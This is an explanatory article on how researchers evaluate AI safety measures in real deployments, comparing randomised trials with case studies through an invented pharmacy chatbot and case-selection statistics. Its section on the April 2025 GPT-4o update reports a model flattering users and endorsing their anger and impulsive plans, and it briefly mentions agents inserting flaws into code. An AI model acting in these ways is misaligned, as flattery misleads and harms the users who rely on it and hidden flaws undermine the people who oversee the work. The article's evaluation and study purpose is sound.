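# Case studies of AI safety measures in real deployments

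## Why study cases when a randomised trial would give a cleaner answer?

A case study of an AI safety measure closely examines one instance in which the measure worked, failed or made no difference in an AI system already in use. Researchers use case studies when they want to know whether and how a measure prevented harm but cannot randomly assign who receives it. The methods come mostly from political science, programme evaluation and accident investigation, and the subjects include automated vehicles, public agencies and AI laboratories.

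A safety measure is anything that someone adds to an AI system, or to its use, to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter, a monitor, a check before release or review by a person. In an invented example, an online pharmacy's chatbot answers customers' questions. Software flags any answer that looks dangerous, such as an unusual dose, and a pharmacist reads the flagged answers before customers see them. The pharmacist's review is the safety measure. The deployment is that chatbot in that pharmacy, with its customers, its staff and the rules they work under. (A developer's internal use of its own model is also a deployment.) A case is one bounded instance that a researcher studies in depth, such as the whole deployment, the week in which a wrong dose got past the pharmacist, or the release of a new version. The population is all the cases to which the researcher means a finding to apply, perhaps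 every pharmacy chatbot with human review or every chatbot that gives medical advice.

The claim that the pharmacist's review prevented harm depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case if the measure had been different. Here, the counterfactual is the same pharmacy, with the same customers in the same week, but with nobody reading the flagged answers. No one can observe this. Wrong doses may fall after the pharmacist starts work because the developer released a better model that month. Comparing the pharmacy with others that have no reviewer is hardly more reliable, since a firm that pays for a pharmacist's time probably takes other precautions too.

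### What random assignment achieves

Random assignment lets an evaluator estimate what would have happened without the safety measure. If a coin toss decides which customers' flagged answers go to the pharmacist, the two groups will on average be alike in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in harm beyond what chance would produce then comes from the review. For this reason, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises evaluators to look for a workable experiment first. It also points out that experiments are easier with software than with, say, road building, because the operator controls who can use the system and when. An evaluator can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use the system.

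Companies that run large chatbots routinely run randomised trials. In a split test, also called an A/B test, the company sends a random share of users to one version of the product and compares them with users of another. A staged rollout allows a similar comparison if the order of the stages is random. For example, if half the sites get a new filter in March and the rest in June, the two groups can be compared in the months between. Trials of AI are also becoming common outside these companies. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, counted registrations in two trial registries that economists use and found AI interventions on track to make up one in five trials in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years before. The count includes any intervention that uses AI, with no separate figure for trials of safety measures.

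A randomised trial works best when a safety measure acts on one user at a time and the harm it targets is fairly common and appears within days. Many safety measures do not meet all three conditions.

### Rare harms

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 chatbot sessions and a new filter would halve that rate. A standard approximation gives the number of sessions that each group, or arm, of the trial needs:

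n per arm = 7.84 × (r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

Here r1 is the harm rate without the filter and r2 is the rate with it. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the filter does nothing, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the halving, if it is real, at 80% (the trial's power). With r1 = 0.00001 and r2 = 0.000005, the sum is 0.000015 and the squared difference is 0.000000000025. Dividing the sum by the squared difference gives 600,000, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 4.7 million sessions per arm.

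Whenever a measure halves the rate of harm, the formula reduces to roughly 47 divided by r1, so the trial has to run until about 47 harms have occurred in the unprotected arm and about 24 in the protected one. How long that takes depends on traffic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The last column below conservatively assumes one session per user per week and includes every session in the trial.

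| Harm rate without the filter | Sessions per arm | Sessions in both arms | Time at 800 million sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 9.4 million | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 94 million | 20 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million | 940 million | 8 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.7 billion | 9.4 billion | 12 weeks |

The companies behind the largest chatbots can run trials on harms that seem very rare, and for some harms they need only a small fraction of their traffic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported a company estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial could detect a halving of that rate with about 67,000 users per arm. But the invented pharmacy, with 1,000 sessions a day, would need almost 26 years to detect the halving of a 1-in-100,000 harm.

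These figures also assume that someone recognises every harm and never mistakes a harmless session for a harmful one. If an automatic detector wrongly flags one session in 1,000, false flags far outnumber real harms, and the sample needed for the 1-in-100,000 case rises from 4.7 million sessions per arm to about 630 million unless people check the flags by hand. Some harms that worry safety researchers, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon, may never have happened in a given deployment, so a trial there could not count them however much traffic it had.

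### Few developers, spillovers, ethics and change

Some measures apply to a whole company. A rule that lets a safety team veto a release affects every user of the model at once, so a trial would have to randomise developers, and few companies develop the most capable models. Suppose six of them drew lots and three adopted the rule. There are 20 ways to pick three from six, so even if all three adopters did better than all three others, chance alone would produce that result in one draw out of 20. The UK guidance lists the likely sample size among the conditions that decide whether an experiment is feasible, and recommends deciding early whether to randomise individuals or whole sites.

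A trial also relies on one participant's treatment not affecting the others. Drug trials can usually keep a pill away from the control group, but AI trials often can't control exposure as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in the control group may use a commercial AI tool at home, "after hours", and that search engines now bring AI to people who never asked for it. In trials of safety measures, effects that spread between groups can make the benefit look smaller or larger than it is. Where several AI agents work on the same code, a monitor that stops one agent from inserting a flaw also protects the agents without a monitor, so the measured benefit shrinks. The measured benefit grows if the safety measure pushes harm into the control group. In an invented example, a filter turns away 100 fraudsters, and 40 of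 them succeed through accounts in the unfiltered arm, where another 100 were already committing fraud. The trial records 0 frauds against 140, which overstates how much fraud the filter prevented.

The usual remedy is to randomise clusters, such as whole firms or teams, so that the leaks stay inside one arm. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same cluster resemble one another and each adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ measures the resemblance. With clusters of 100 and a ρ of 0.01, again invented values, the trial needs about twice as many people.

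The more confident people are that a safety measure works, the harder it is to justify withholding it for a trial. Assigning a filter by lottery seems fair when nobody knows whether it helps, but leaving half the users without it is hard to defend if most people expect it to prevent suicides. A staggered rollout only shortens the time those users go unprotected. Tests of misuse are even harder to justify, since a realistic trial would ask people to attempt something dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend harmless proxy tasks instead, and want researchers to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before they extend the findings to the dangerous one. They suggest requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, a modest threshold that a proxy could pass while leaving almost three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

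The AI system may also change during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run human uplift studies, which are trials of how far language models improve people's performance. The practitioners described models that changed mid-study and participants whose skill with AI kept shifting. Researchers can freeze one version of the model for the trial, but the result then applies to a version that users may no longer have. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models advance from week to week while a large study with human subjects can take months, and they propose forecasting the results for new models from cheaper benchmark scores. The forecast would rest on the assumption that benchmark scores relate to harm in the new model as they did in earlier ones, which is part of what researchers would want to test.

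### What the 2026 guidelines ask of a trial

Even when trials are possible, their quality varies a good deal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 requirements, most of them borrowed from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines cover trials that randomise people's access to AI, but much of the advice also applies to trials of safety measures. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

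Researchers should name one primary outcome before they collect data and keep to it. They should also record how they think the intervention works and how it might fail. During the trial, they should pin the model version and track what participants actually used. The unit of randomisation should match how effects could spread. Researchers should report harms in both arms, including psychological harms and those that are not statistically significant. To test whether an effect differs between groups of users, they should expect to need about four times the sample required for the average effect.

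For new causal claims, the guidelines also require a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the intervention did nothing) below 0.005, rather than the customary 0.05. They allow some relaxation for replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. In the worked example, the stricter threshold raises the requirement from 4.7 million sessions per arm to about 8 million. Vaccaro and colleagues instead keep the 0.05 threshold and ask for 95% power, which also requires more sessions, because they consider missing a dangerous increase in someone's capability worse than a false alarm. That reasoning fits tests of dangerous capability. In a test of a safety measure, a false positive is the worse error because it leads people to rely on a filter that does nothing, so the stricter threshold seems the better default.

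Actual studies fall far short of these numbers. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. With 110 people split equally between two arms, a trial with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power can detect a fall in a bad outcome from 50% to 25%, but it would miss most smaller improvements.

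### When the experiment measures the wrong thing

A large randomised trial does not help if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had run several checks before the release, including a split test, and they failed. The fullest account is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries later covered the episode for *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

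The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those in the release process measured sycophancy. The split test gave a small number of users the new version and collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and their usage. These users appeared to like the new version and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily. The warning came from some of the expert testers, staff who talk to each new model at length before launch, who said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

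The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the company weighed the testers' unease against the positive numbers and launched. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and that night staff changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

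During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tentative explanation in the post-mortem is that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. If so, user approval helped to shape the model in training and was then used to grade it in the split test, which made the test poorly suited to catching an error that came from approval itself.

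Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, show that randomised experiments can favour flattery on one outcome and count against it on another. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in all, people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic AI or one that did not simply take their side. One experiment used written scenarios, and the other used a live conversation about a real conflict from the participant's own life. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again, which is roughly the pattern in OpenAI's split test. But the sycophantic answers also made them surer that they were in the right, and reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise mend the conflict by 28% in the scenarios and 10% in the live conversations. These are stated intentions after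 a single exchange, so they are weak evidence of what people went on to do.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and split tests looked good. It also promised to make sycophancy tests part of the release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce subtle updates. It has visibly followed through on some of this. The system card for GPT-5, the model that later replaced GPT-4o as the default, describes early split tests that measured sycophancy directly. According to a passage from the card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prevalence fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. That comparison covers a whole new model, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update also only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries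 report that the restored version was sycophantic too, and that chief executive Sam Altman had said the same of "the last couple of" updates.

### Dividing the work

A trial estimates how much a measure reduces harm on average across everyone in the study. A company needs that number to decide whether a filter for millions of people is worth its cost, and a case study cannot supply it. The GPT-4o episode doesn't show how many users the flattery harmed, or whether the new reward signal would have caused the trouble by itself. To find out, OpenAI could train versions with one change each, assign users to them at random, and this time measure sycophancy.

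The episode does show how the failure happened. A change in training introduced a fault, the checks did not test for it, and the decision to launch gave user ratings more weight than the testers' doubts. A larger split test with the same outcome would have confirmed more precisely that users liked the update. Tracing the causes of a failure from one case requires its own rules of evidence, and researchers also need to consider that they know about this case because it went wrong in public.

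Some researchers would go further and stop trying to estimate an average effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a test of a draft protocol with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should aim instead to describe in detail how people work with the AI. That is reasonable for laboratory studies with a few dozen volunteers, but much less persuasive for a chatbot with enough users to fill both arms of a trial in an afternoon. The UK guidance takes a middle position, in which evaluators can combine an experiment with methods that trace how, why and for whom a change came about, particularly where the AI is introduced into a complicated organisation alongside other changes. Under the 2026 guidelines, trial teams should likewise keep chat logs and interview participants, because the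 numbers show what happened but not how or why. A pharmacy that knows its reviewer halves the number of wrong doses on average still has to learn whether that depends on an experienced pharmacist, a short queue of flagged answers, or a filter that flags the right ones.

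## What can a single case show about a safety measure?

A trial can show that a safety measure reduces harm on average without showing whether it made the difference in a particular case. Suppose a customer of the invented pharmacy takes a wrong dose during a week when nobody is reviewing flagged answers. The managers want to know how many wrong doses a pharmacist would prevent per thousand customers, to decide whether to pay for one. The customer's lawyer wants to know whether a pharmacist would have prevented this wrong dose. Even a perfect trial usually gives the lawyer only a range for the probability that a pharmacist would have prevented it.

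*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) illustrates the gap with a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. If it helps one child in three and does nothing for the others, half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, so the chance that it helped Ann is 50%. But the medicine might instead help two children in three and make the remaining third ill. A trial would then produce the same totals, but the medicine would certainly have helped Ann. Enrolling more children would not show which version is true, because both predict the same result at any sample size.

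### How wide the range is

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the limits of that range. The quantity the lawyer needs is what they call the probability of necessity. Applied to a missing safety measure, it is the probability that the measure would have prevented a harm, given that the harm occurred without it. If r1 is the harm rate without the measure and r2 the lower rate with it, the bounds are:

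lower bound = (r1 − r2) / r1

upper bound = (the smaller of r1 and 1 − r2) / r1

In a hypothetical trial, 12% of customers take a wrong dose when nobody reviews their answers, and 4% do when a pharmacist reviews them. If a customer took a wrong dose without a review, the probability that a review would have prevented it is at least (12 − 4) / 12, or 67%, and at most 12 / 12, or 100%.

With 1,000 customers in each arm, that is 120 wrong doses without review and 40 with it. If the review never causes a wrong dose, the pharmacist would have prevented 80 of the 120, or 67%. But she may sometimes introduce an error, perhaps by "correcting" a dose that was right or by delaying an urgent answer until the customer guesses. If all 40 wrong doses in the reviewed arm arose that way, the review would have prevented all 120 of the wrong doses that occur without it. The net reduction is 80 in either case.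 Anyone confident that a measure never causes the harm it targets can treat 67% as the answer. That assumption seems safer for a filter that only deletes text than for a person who rewrites it.

The lower bound is 50% when a filter exactly halves a harm, and it passes 50% when the harm rate without the measure is more than double the rate with it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as their test of legal responsibility. That test is a cautious reading of "more probable than not", because the actual probability may be higher than the lower bound.

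Both bounds assume that the two groups would have swapped harm rates if they had swapped positions. Random assignment makes this true on average. Tian and Pearl show why this matters with an invented example of a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug die, against 14 of 1,000 who go without. From those rates alone, the drug may be to blame for as few as one in eight deaths among its users. Outside the trial, people choose for themselves, and 2 of 1,000 users die, against 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the trial's rate, 28 of these 2,000 people would die if nobody took the drug, and the 28 non-users who died already account for all of them. So none of the users would have died without the drug, and it killed both of those who did die. The trial's average was correct, but it described people who had not chosen the drug. A pharmacy that decides to go without a reviewer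 may likewise differ from one that a trial assigns to go without.

Investigators may also be unsure whether the measure was running at the time. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) handles uncertain exposure by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure happened, given the known outcome. If the pharmacy's records make it 80% likely that nobody reviewed the answer, the lawyer's range falls from 67–100% to 53–80%.

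The same invented trial gives quite different ranges when the measure was in place.

| What happened | What the researcher asks | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, wrong dose | Would the review have prevented it? | 67% | 100% |
| Review, no wrong dose | Did the review prevent one? | 8% | 12.5% |
| Review, wrong dose | Did the review cause it? | 0% | 100% |

Of the 1,000 reviewed customers, 960 came to no harm. The review prevented harm to between 80 and 120 of them, but most of the 960 would have been fine without it. A researcher who picks one unharmed customer will therefore probably pick someone the review made no difference to, even though the review works well.

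### When nothing happens

A safety failure leaves evidence to investigate, such as an injured customer, a wrong answer and the time it happened, while a success usually leaves nothing unusual to examine. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) discusses a definition of safety as a "dynamic non-event", which comes from research on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Under this definition, people prevent accidents by continually adjusting their work. An outsider who sees only that no accident happened cannot tell whether this effort or luck was responsible.

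In 2005, Norway's transport ministry asked the country's accident investigation board whether a wave of reorganisations had made flying less safe. According to Lofquist (2010), in *The art of measuring nothing*, the board answered that safety remained high, but that accidents were so rare that accident statistics could hardly show whether it had improved or worsened. The board added that harmful effects of such changes seldom appear as accidents for several years. Pilots and air traffic controllers thought that safety had declined noticeably over the previous five years. Staff may dislike a reorganisation for other reasons, so their view doesn't prove that safety declined, but it could have declined without yet causing more accidents.

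A likelihood ratio quantifies how strongly a clean record supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the record if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For example, the two explanations might be that a safety measure stops 90% of harmful attempts and that it stops none. If attempts arrive independently of one another and the expected number of harms is m, the probability of seeing none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718.

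If 0.1 attempts were expected over the period, the effective measure would let through 0.01 on average and the useless one 0.1. Their chances of a clean record would be 99% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.1, so someone who began with even odds that the measure works should raise the probability to 52% after seeing a clean record. If 10 attempts were expected, the effective measure would let through 1 on average and the useless one 10. Their chances of a clean record would then be 37% and 0.0045%, a ratio of about 8,100.

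These ratios assume that the researcher knows how many attempts to expect, which is often the hardest thing to find out. Suppose the researcher thinks 0.1 and 10 expected attempts are equally likely. Averaged over both, the chance of a clean record is 68% with the effective measure and 45% with the useless one, so the ratio drops to 1.5. The record may be clean simply because hardly anyone tried. Undetected harms also weaken the evidence. If 10 attempts were expected but people would notice only one in ten successful attempts, the ratio falls from 8,100 to about 2.5.

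### Was the measure challenged?

Engineers who assess safety software count demands, the occasions when the software has to act, because running time alone shows little about whether it works. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), critical software that acts on demand typically has to handle a fixed number of random demands without failing. Vehicles face hazards more or less continuously, so their assessors count miles. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of automated vehicles, 95% confidence that failures are rarer than some limit means that a vehicle that fails more often than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. Reaching that confidence for a limit of one failure per million miles takes about 3 million failure-free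 miles.

For a filter or a reviewer, the demands are the dangerous answers that reach it. One way to count them is to start with the answers the measure flagged. Many flags will be false alarms, so if the log has 200 flagged answers, the pharmacy could ask a second pharmacist to judge a random 50 without knowing what the first decided. If 10 of those were dangerous, about 40 of the 200 probably were. The second pharmacist should also check a sample of unflagged answers, because the log leaves out dangerous answers that the filter missed.

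A near miss shows that a hazard got past a safeguard before something else stopped it, for example when a customer rings to query an odd dose that both the filter and the pharmacist had passed. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, but someone has to notice and report them. Counting them doesn't always solve the problem of non-events. In the Norwegian case, Lofquist found that the damage he was observing inside the air navigation service didn't appear in incident or accident reports.

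In a deliberate test, the researcher already knows the right answers. The pharmacy could slip 20 wrong doses into the review queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching anyone. If the pharmacist catches all 20, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that she catches at least 86% of errors of that kind, but not of errors in general. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this limit for the protection system of a nuclear reactor. A long run of passes could mean that the system has no faults, or that the tests are so alike that passing one amounts to passing them all, and more passes do not show which is true. If a cautious assessor has ruled out a faultless system, more passes can eventually be a reason for less confidence, because similarity between the tests becomes the more likely explanation. The pharmacy would therefore learn more from a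 mixture of errors than from 20 misplaced decimal points, since those are so similar that they are closer to one test than to 20.

Accidental faults can reveal what a safety measure had been preventing. If a filter breaks for a weekend and five dangerous answers a day reach customers, up from none, the filter was probably blocking such answers before. The comparison is weaker if whatever broke the filter also made dangerous answers more likely, as a surge of unusual questions might. A fault in the AI system itself can test the people who oversee it, as a scoring fault in a child-welfare tool did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

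A count of challenges also becomes outdated as the system changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that as the machine-learning core of a vehicle evolves, so does the set of failures that its safety subsystem has to tolerate. Similarly, when a chatbot's model is updated, its filter's record against the old model's errors may be poor evidence of how well it will catch the new model's errors.

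### One case and many observations

The best-known objection to drawing causal conclusions from a single case is that one observation cannot identify a cause, as the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argue in their 1994 book *Designing Social Inquiry*. Suppose a researcher knows only that the pharmacy hired a reviewer and had no wrong doses that month. A better model might explain the result equally well, a customer might have taken a wrong dose and told nobody, or the pharmacy might just have had a lucky month. Luck would remain a possibility even if the researcher could compare the pharmacy with a perfectly matched one that had no reviewer.

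This objection applies to a single observation, and a case normally contains many. King, Keohane and Verba accept this and advise researchers to look within the same case for other things their explanation predicts. In the pharmacy, a researcher can check whether the filter flagged the answer, whether the pharmacist opened it, what she changed and which version the customer read. Critics of their book think this still treats case evidence too much like a small survey. *Case Studies and the Statistical Worldview* (2003), a review of the book, argues that a statistical outlook cannot make sense of the importance researchers sometimes give a single case. Others, including Henry Brady, David Collier and Jason Seawright, call evidence about such steps "causal process observations" and say researchers can add it to the observations in a data set. *Causal Process “Observation”* argues that there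 is no meaningful way to join such information to a quantitative data set.

Separating the lawyer's question from the managers' eases much of this disagreement. Four log entries about one wrong dose could be decisive evidence about that dose, but adding them to the trial's data would not improve its estimate of the average effect, because they do not amount to four customers. If the log shows that the pharmacist changed 50 milligrams to 5 before the customer saw the answer, the 8–12.5% range for an untroubled customer no longer applies, because this customer is known to have been in danger. It is still uncertain whether the customer would have taken the 50 milligrams.

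Dawid and colleagues calculate some of the limits of evidence about intermediate steps. In Ann's case, the lower bound was 50%. If a prescription was her only way to get the medicine, and the medicine cures any child who would otherwise be ill, then learning that she took it puts the probability that the prescription caused her recovery at exactly two thirds. The remaining third is the chance that she would have been healthy anyway. If the medicine instead works through a long chain of identical steps, confirming every step raises the lower bound only from 50% to 58%.

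Checking some steps is more informative than checking others. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the first was knocked over and the last is down. The lower bound on the probability that the first brought down the last is 46.1%. Finding the second domino down raises it to 46.3%, since nobody doubted that it had fallen, while finding the middle one down raises it to 50.1%. Finding any domino still standing drops the lower bound to zero. For the pharmacy, proof that the pharmacist never opened a flagged answer is much more informative than proof that the filter received the answer, which it almost always does. If she never opened it, her review did not protect that customer, whatever its average effect. The paper also finds that knowing the conditions under which a treatment works usually narrows the range more than knowing its steps. Process tracing addresses how to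 weigh evidence about steps against a rival explanation.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

When harm occurs despite a safety measure, the steps also help to show what kind of failure it was. In a design failure, the measure ran as intended and people used it properly, but it still let through a harm it was supposed to stop. For example, the pharmacy's filter might compare every dose with the adult maximum and so pass an overdose for a child. In an implementation failure, the design might have worked, but the pharmacy never put it fully into effect, perhaps because nobody connected the filter to the mobile app. In a failure of use, the measure was in place but people didn't use it as intended, as when a pharmacist approves 300 flagged answers an hour without reading them. Sometimes the threat is outside the measure's scope. A review of doses can't stop a thief from stealing customers'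 records, so the theft isn't evidence that the review is bad at catching wrong doses.

When a safety measure fails, an investigator can ask, in order, whether it was meant to stop this harm, whether it was running as designed, and whether people used it as intended. Dawid and colleagues mention two checks from programme evaluation that correspond to part of this sequence: whether the treatment was received and whether the medicine was ingested. If the answer to all three of the investigator's questions is yes, the design is at fault, which matters to every deployment that shares it. If a pharmacy's filter failed because it was disconnected, other pharmacies have reason to check their connections, but they learn little about how well the filter works when connected.

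People can disagree about where a safety measure's boundaries lie, and they often have a stake in the answer. A developer may blame the pharmacist who approved 300 answers an hour. But if the filter flags that many and the pharmacy employs one reviewer, the pharmacist could never have read them carefully, and it seems fairer to call this a design failure. Because scope is easy to redraw after an accident, investigators should rely on what the developer wrote about the measure beforehand. If no such document exists, they have to argue for a boundary and disclose that they chose it themselves.

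The kind of failure also depends on which measure the investigator examines. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, sycophancy was outside the scope of its offline tests. But the release process as a whole was supposed to keep harmful behaviour from reaching users, so the missing test was a failure of that process's design. If the process required managers to act on the expert testers' doubts, launching anyway was also a failure of use. If it allowed them to put good user ratings ahead of those doubts, they followed the process, and the failure was again one of design.

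## How do researchers choose which deployments to study?

An investigator who wants to know why one pharmacy's filter failed already has a case, but a researcher who wants to learn about pharmacy chatbots in general has to choose which deployments to study. Researchers can often study only two or three, because each may take weeks of interviews and log reading. A deployment that is well suited to one question may be almost useless for another.

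### Why a random draw can mislead

Random sampling works well for opinion polls because pollsters question about a thousand people. It is much less reliable with only a few cases, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) showed with a simulation in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. They took a variable that ranges from 0 to 1, with a true average of 0.5, and had a computer draw 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and another 500 of five cases. The overall average was close to correct for both sets, at 0.499 for the larger samples and 0.508 for the smaller ones. But the averages of individual samples had a standard deviation of 0.128 with five cases, compared with 0.009 with 1,000. With only two cases, the sample average would miss the true average by more than 0.25 one time in four if every value between 0 and 1 were equally common.

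The same problem appears in a hypothetical population of six chatbot deployments. In each, people review some of the answers before users see them, and the operator counts the harmful answers that still reach users.

| Deployment | Answers reviewed | Harmful outputs per 100,000 | Predicted by the line | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50 | 47.55 | 2.45 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
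| B | 20% | 46 | 42.70 | 3.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| C | 30% | 39 | 37.85 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D | 40% | 36 | 33.00 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| E | 50% | 12 | 28.15 | −16.15 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| F | 90% | 15 | 8.75 | 6.25 | 0.79 | 4.36 |

The straight line that best fits the six is

y = 52.4 − 0.485x

where x is the percentage of answers reviewed and y is the predicted number of harmful outputs per 100,000. Each extra 10 percentage points of review goes with about 5 fewer harmful outputs. But two deployments drawn at random could suggest almost anything. D and E imply that 10 more points of review prevent 24 harmful outputs, while E and F imply that more review slightly increases harm. E and F would also put the average at 13.5 harmful outputs, when it is really 33.

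Seawright and Gerring conclude that researchers who can study only a few cases should choose them deliberately. Their article describes seven kinds of case and how to find each in a large dataset. They warn that the statistical versions of these methods need a reasonably large population of cases and reliable data on the main variables. Six deployments are far too few for a real analysis, but using six keeps the arithmetic short.

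### Typical, deviant and influential cases

A residual is a deployment's observed result minus the result the line predicts. C's residual is the closest to zero of the six, which makes C the typical case. Researchers study a typical case to learn why the general pattern holds. In C, they would follow answers through the review queue to see whether reviewers catch the harmful ones. Seawright and Gerring point out that a typical case can also count against the theory. If C's reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the lower harm in heavily reviewed deployments probably has another cause. Perhaps richer firms hire more reviewers and buy better models.

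A deviant case lies far from the line. E should have about 28 harmful outputs per 100,000 but has only 12, so something other than the amount of review may be protecting its users. A researcher would look for a stricter filter, users who ask safer questions, or software that picks out the riskiest half of the answers for review. Staff at E may also be failing to record harm, or E may have had a lucky period. If targeted review seems to explain the gap, the researcher should measure it in all six deployments and fit the model again. E should then move closer to its predicted value. If it does not, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

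Influential cases are those that most affect the fitted line, and finding them takes two more measures. Leverage shows how strongly a deployment could pull the line, given how far its review rate lies from the average:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S

Here n is the number of deployments, x̄ is their average review rate, and S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over all of them. With an average of 40% and a sum of 4,000, F's leverage is 1/6 + 2,500/4,000, or 0.79, and E's is 0.19. The formula does not use the outcome, so a researcher can calculate leverage before anyone counts the harmful outputs.

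Cook's distance combines leverage with the residual to measure how much the fitted line would change without a given deployment:

Cook's distance = e² / (2s²) × h / (1 − h)²

In this formula, e is the residual, h is the leverage, and s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − 2, or about 81.8. The 2 in front of s² is the number of values that define the line, its intercept and slope. E scores about 0.5 and F about 4.4. According to Seawright's (2025) teaching slides, *Case Selection*, analysts usually treat a score of 1 or more as substantial influence.

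F has a modest residual because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Without F, the slope would steepen from −0.485 to −0.86, and the new line would predict an impossible −15 harmful outputs for F. Without E, the slope would change only to −0.44. A researcher visiting F should therefore first check whether someone read 90% of the answers or the software only put them in a queue, and whether F counts harmful outputs in the same way as the others. If the figures are right, the relationship may not be linear, perhaps because reviewers who have to read nearly everything read it less carefully. F might also belong to a different population, such as services whose users ask unusually risky questions.

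Studying F can change the other labels. If F doesn't belong with the rest, B becomes the typical case, with a residual of 0.8 from the line through the remaining five. D would lie 8 above that line, slightly farther from it than E, which would lie 7.4 below. Seawright and Gerring caution that a case can lie exactly on a badly specified line and still be unusual in important ways, so it makes sense to check the influential cases before relying on a typical one.

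### Extreme and diverse cases

An extreme case lies far from the average on a single variable. F is extreme on review, at 1.8 standard deviations above the average. Researchers can find an extreme case from the distribution of that variable alone, without a causal theory, so the rule is useful early in a project. Seawright and Gerring regard it as purely exploratory and want researchers to keep the rest of the population in mind. For example, a study of the two deployments with the most harmful outputs selects on the outcome and would mislead anyone who took those two as representative.

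Researchers looking for different kinds of case can make quite different choices, even from the same dataset. Seawright and Gerring applied their rules to 1995 figures on countries' wealth and democracy. Twenty-six countries lay close enough to the prediction to count as typical. Qatar and Saudi Arabia tied as the most extreme on democracy, eight countries including Cuba and Singapore were strongly deviant, and Nepal was by far the most influential.

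A set of diverse cases covers the range of variation. For review rates, a researcher might take A, D and F. A researcher could also take one case from each category, such as a design failure, an implementation failure and a failure of use. This requires knowing the categories in advance, and cases within each should be fairly alike. Seawright and Gerring think a diverse set probably has a stronger claim to represent the population than any other small sample, though it distorts proportions. If 95% of failures were failures of use, a sample with one failure of each kind would not show that.

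### Comparing similar and different deployments

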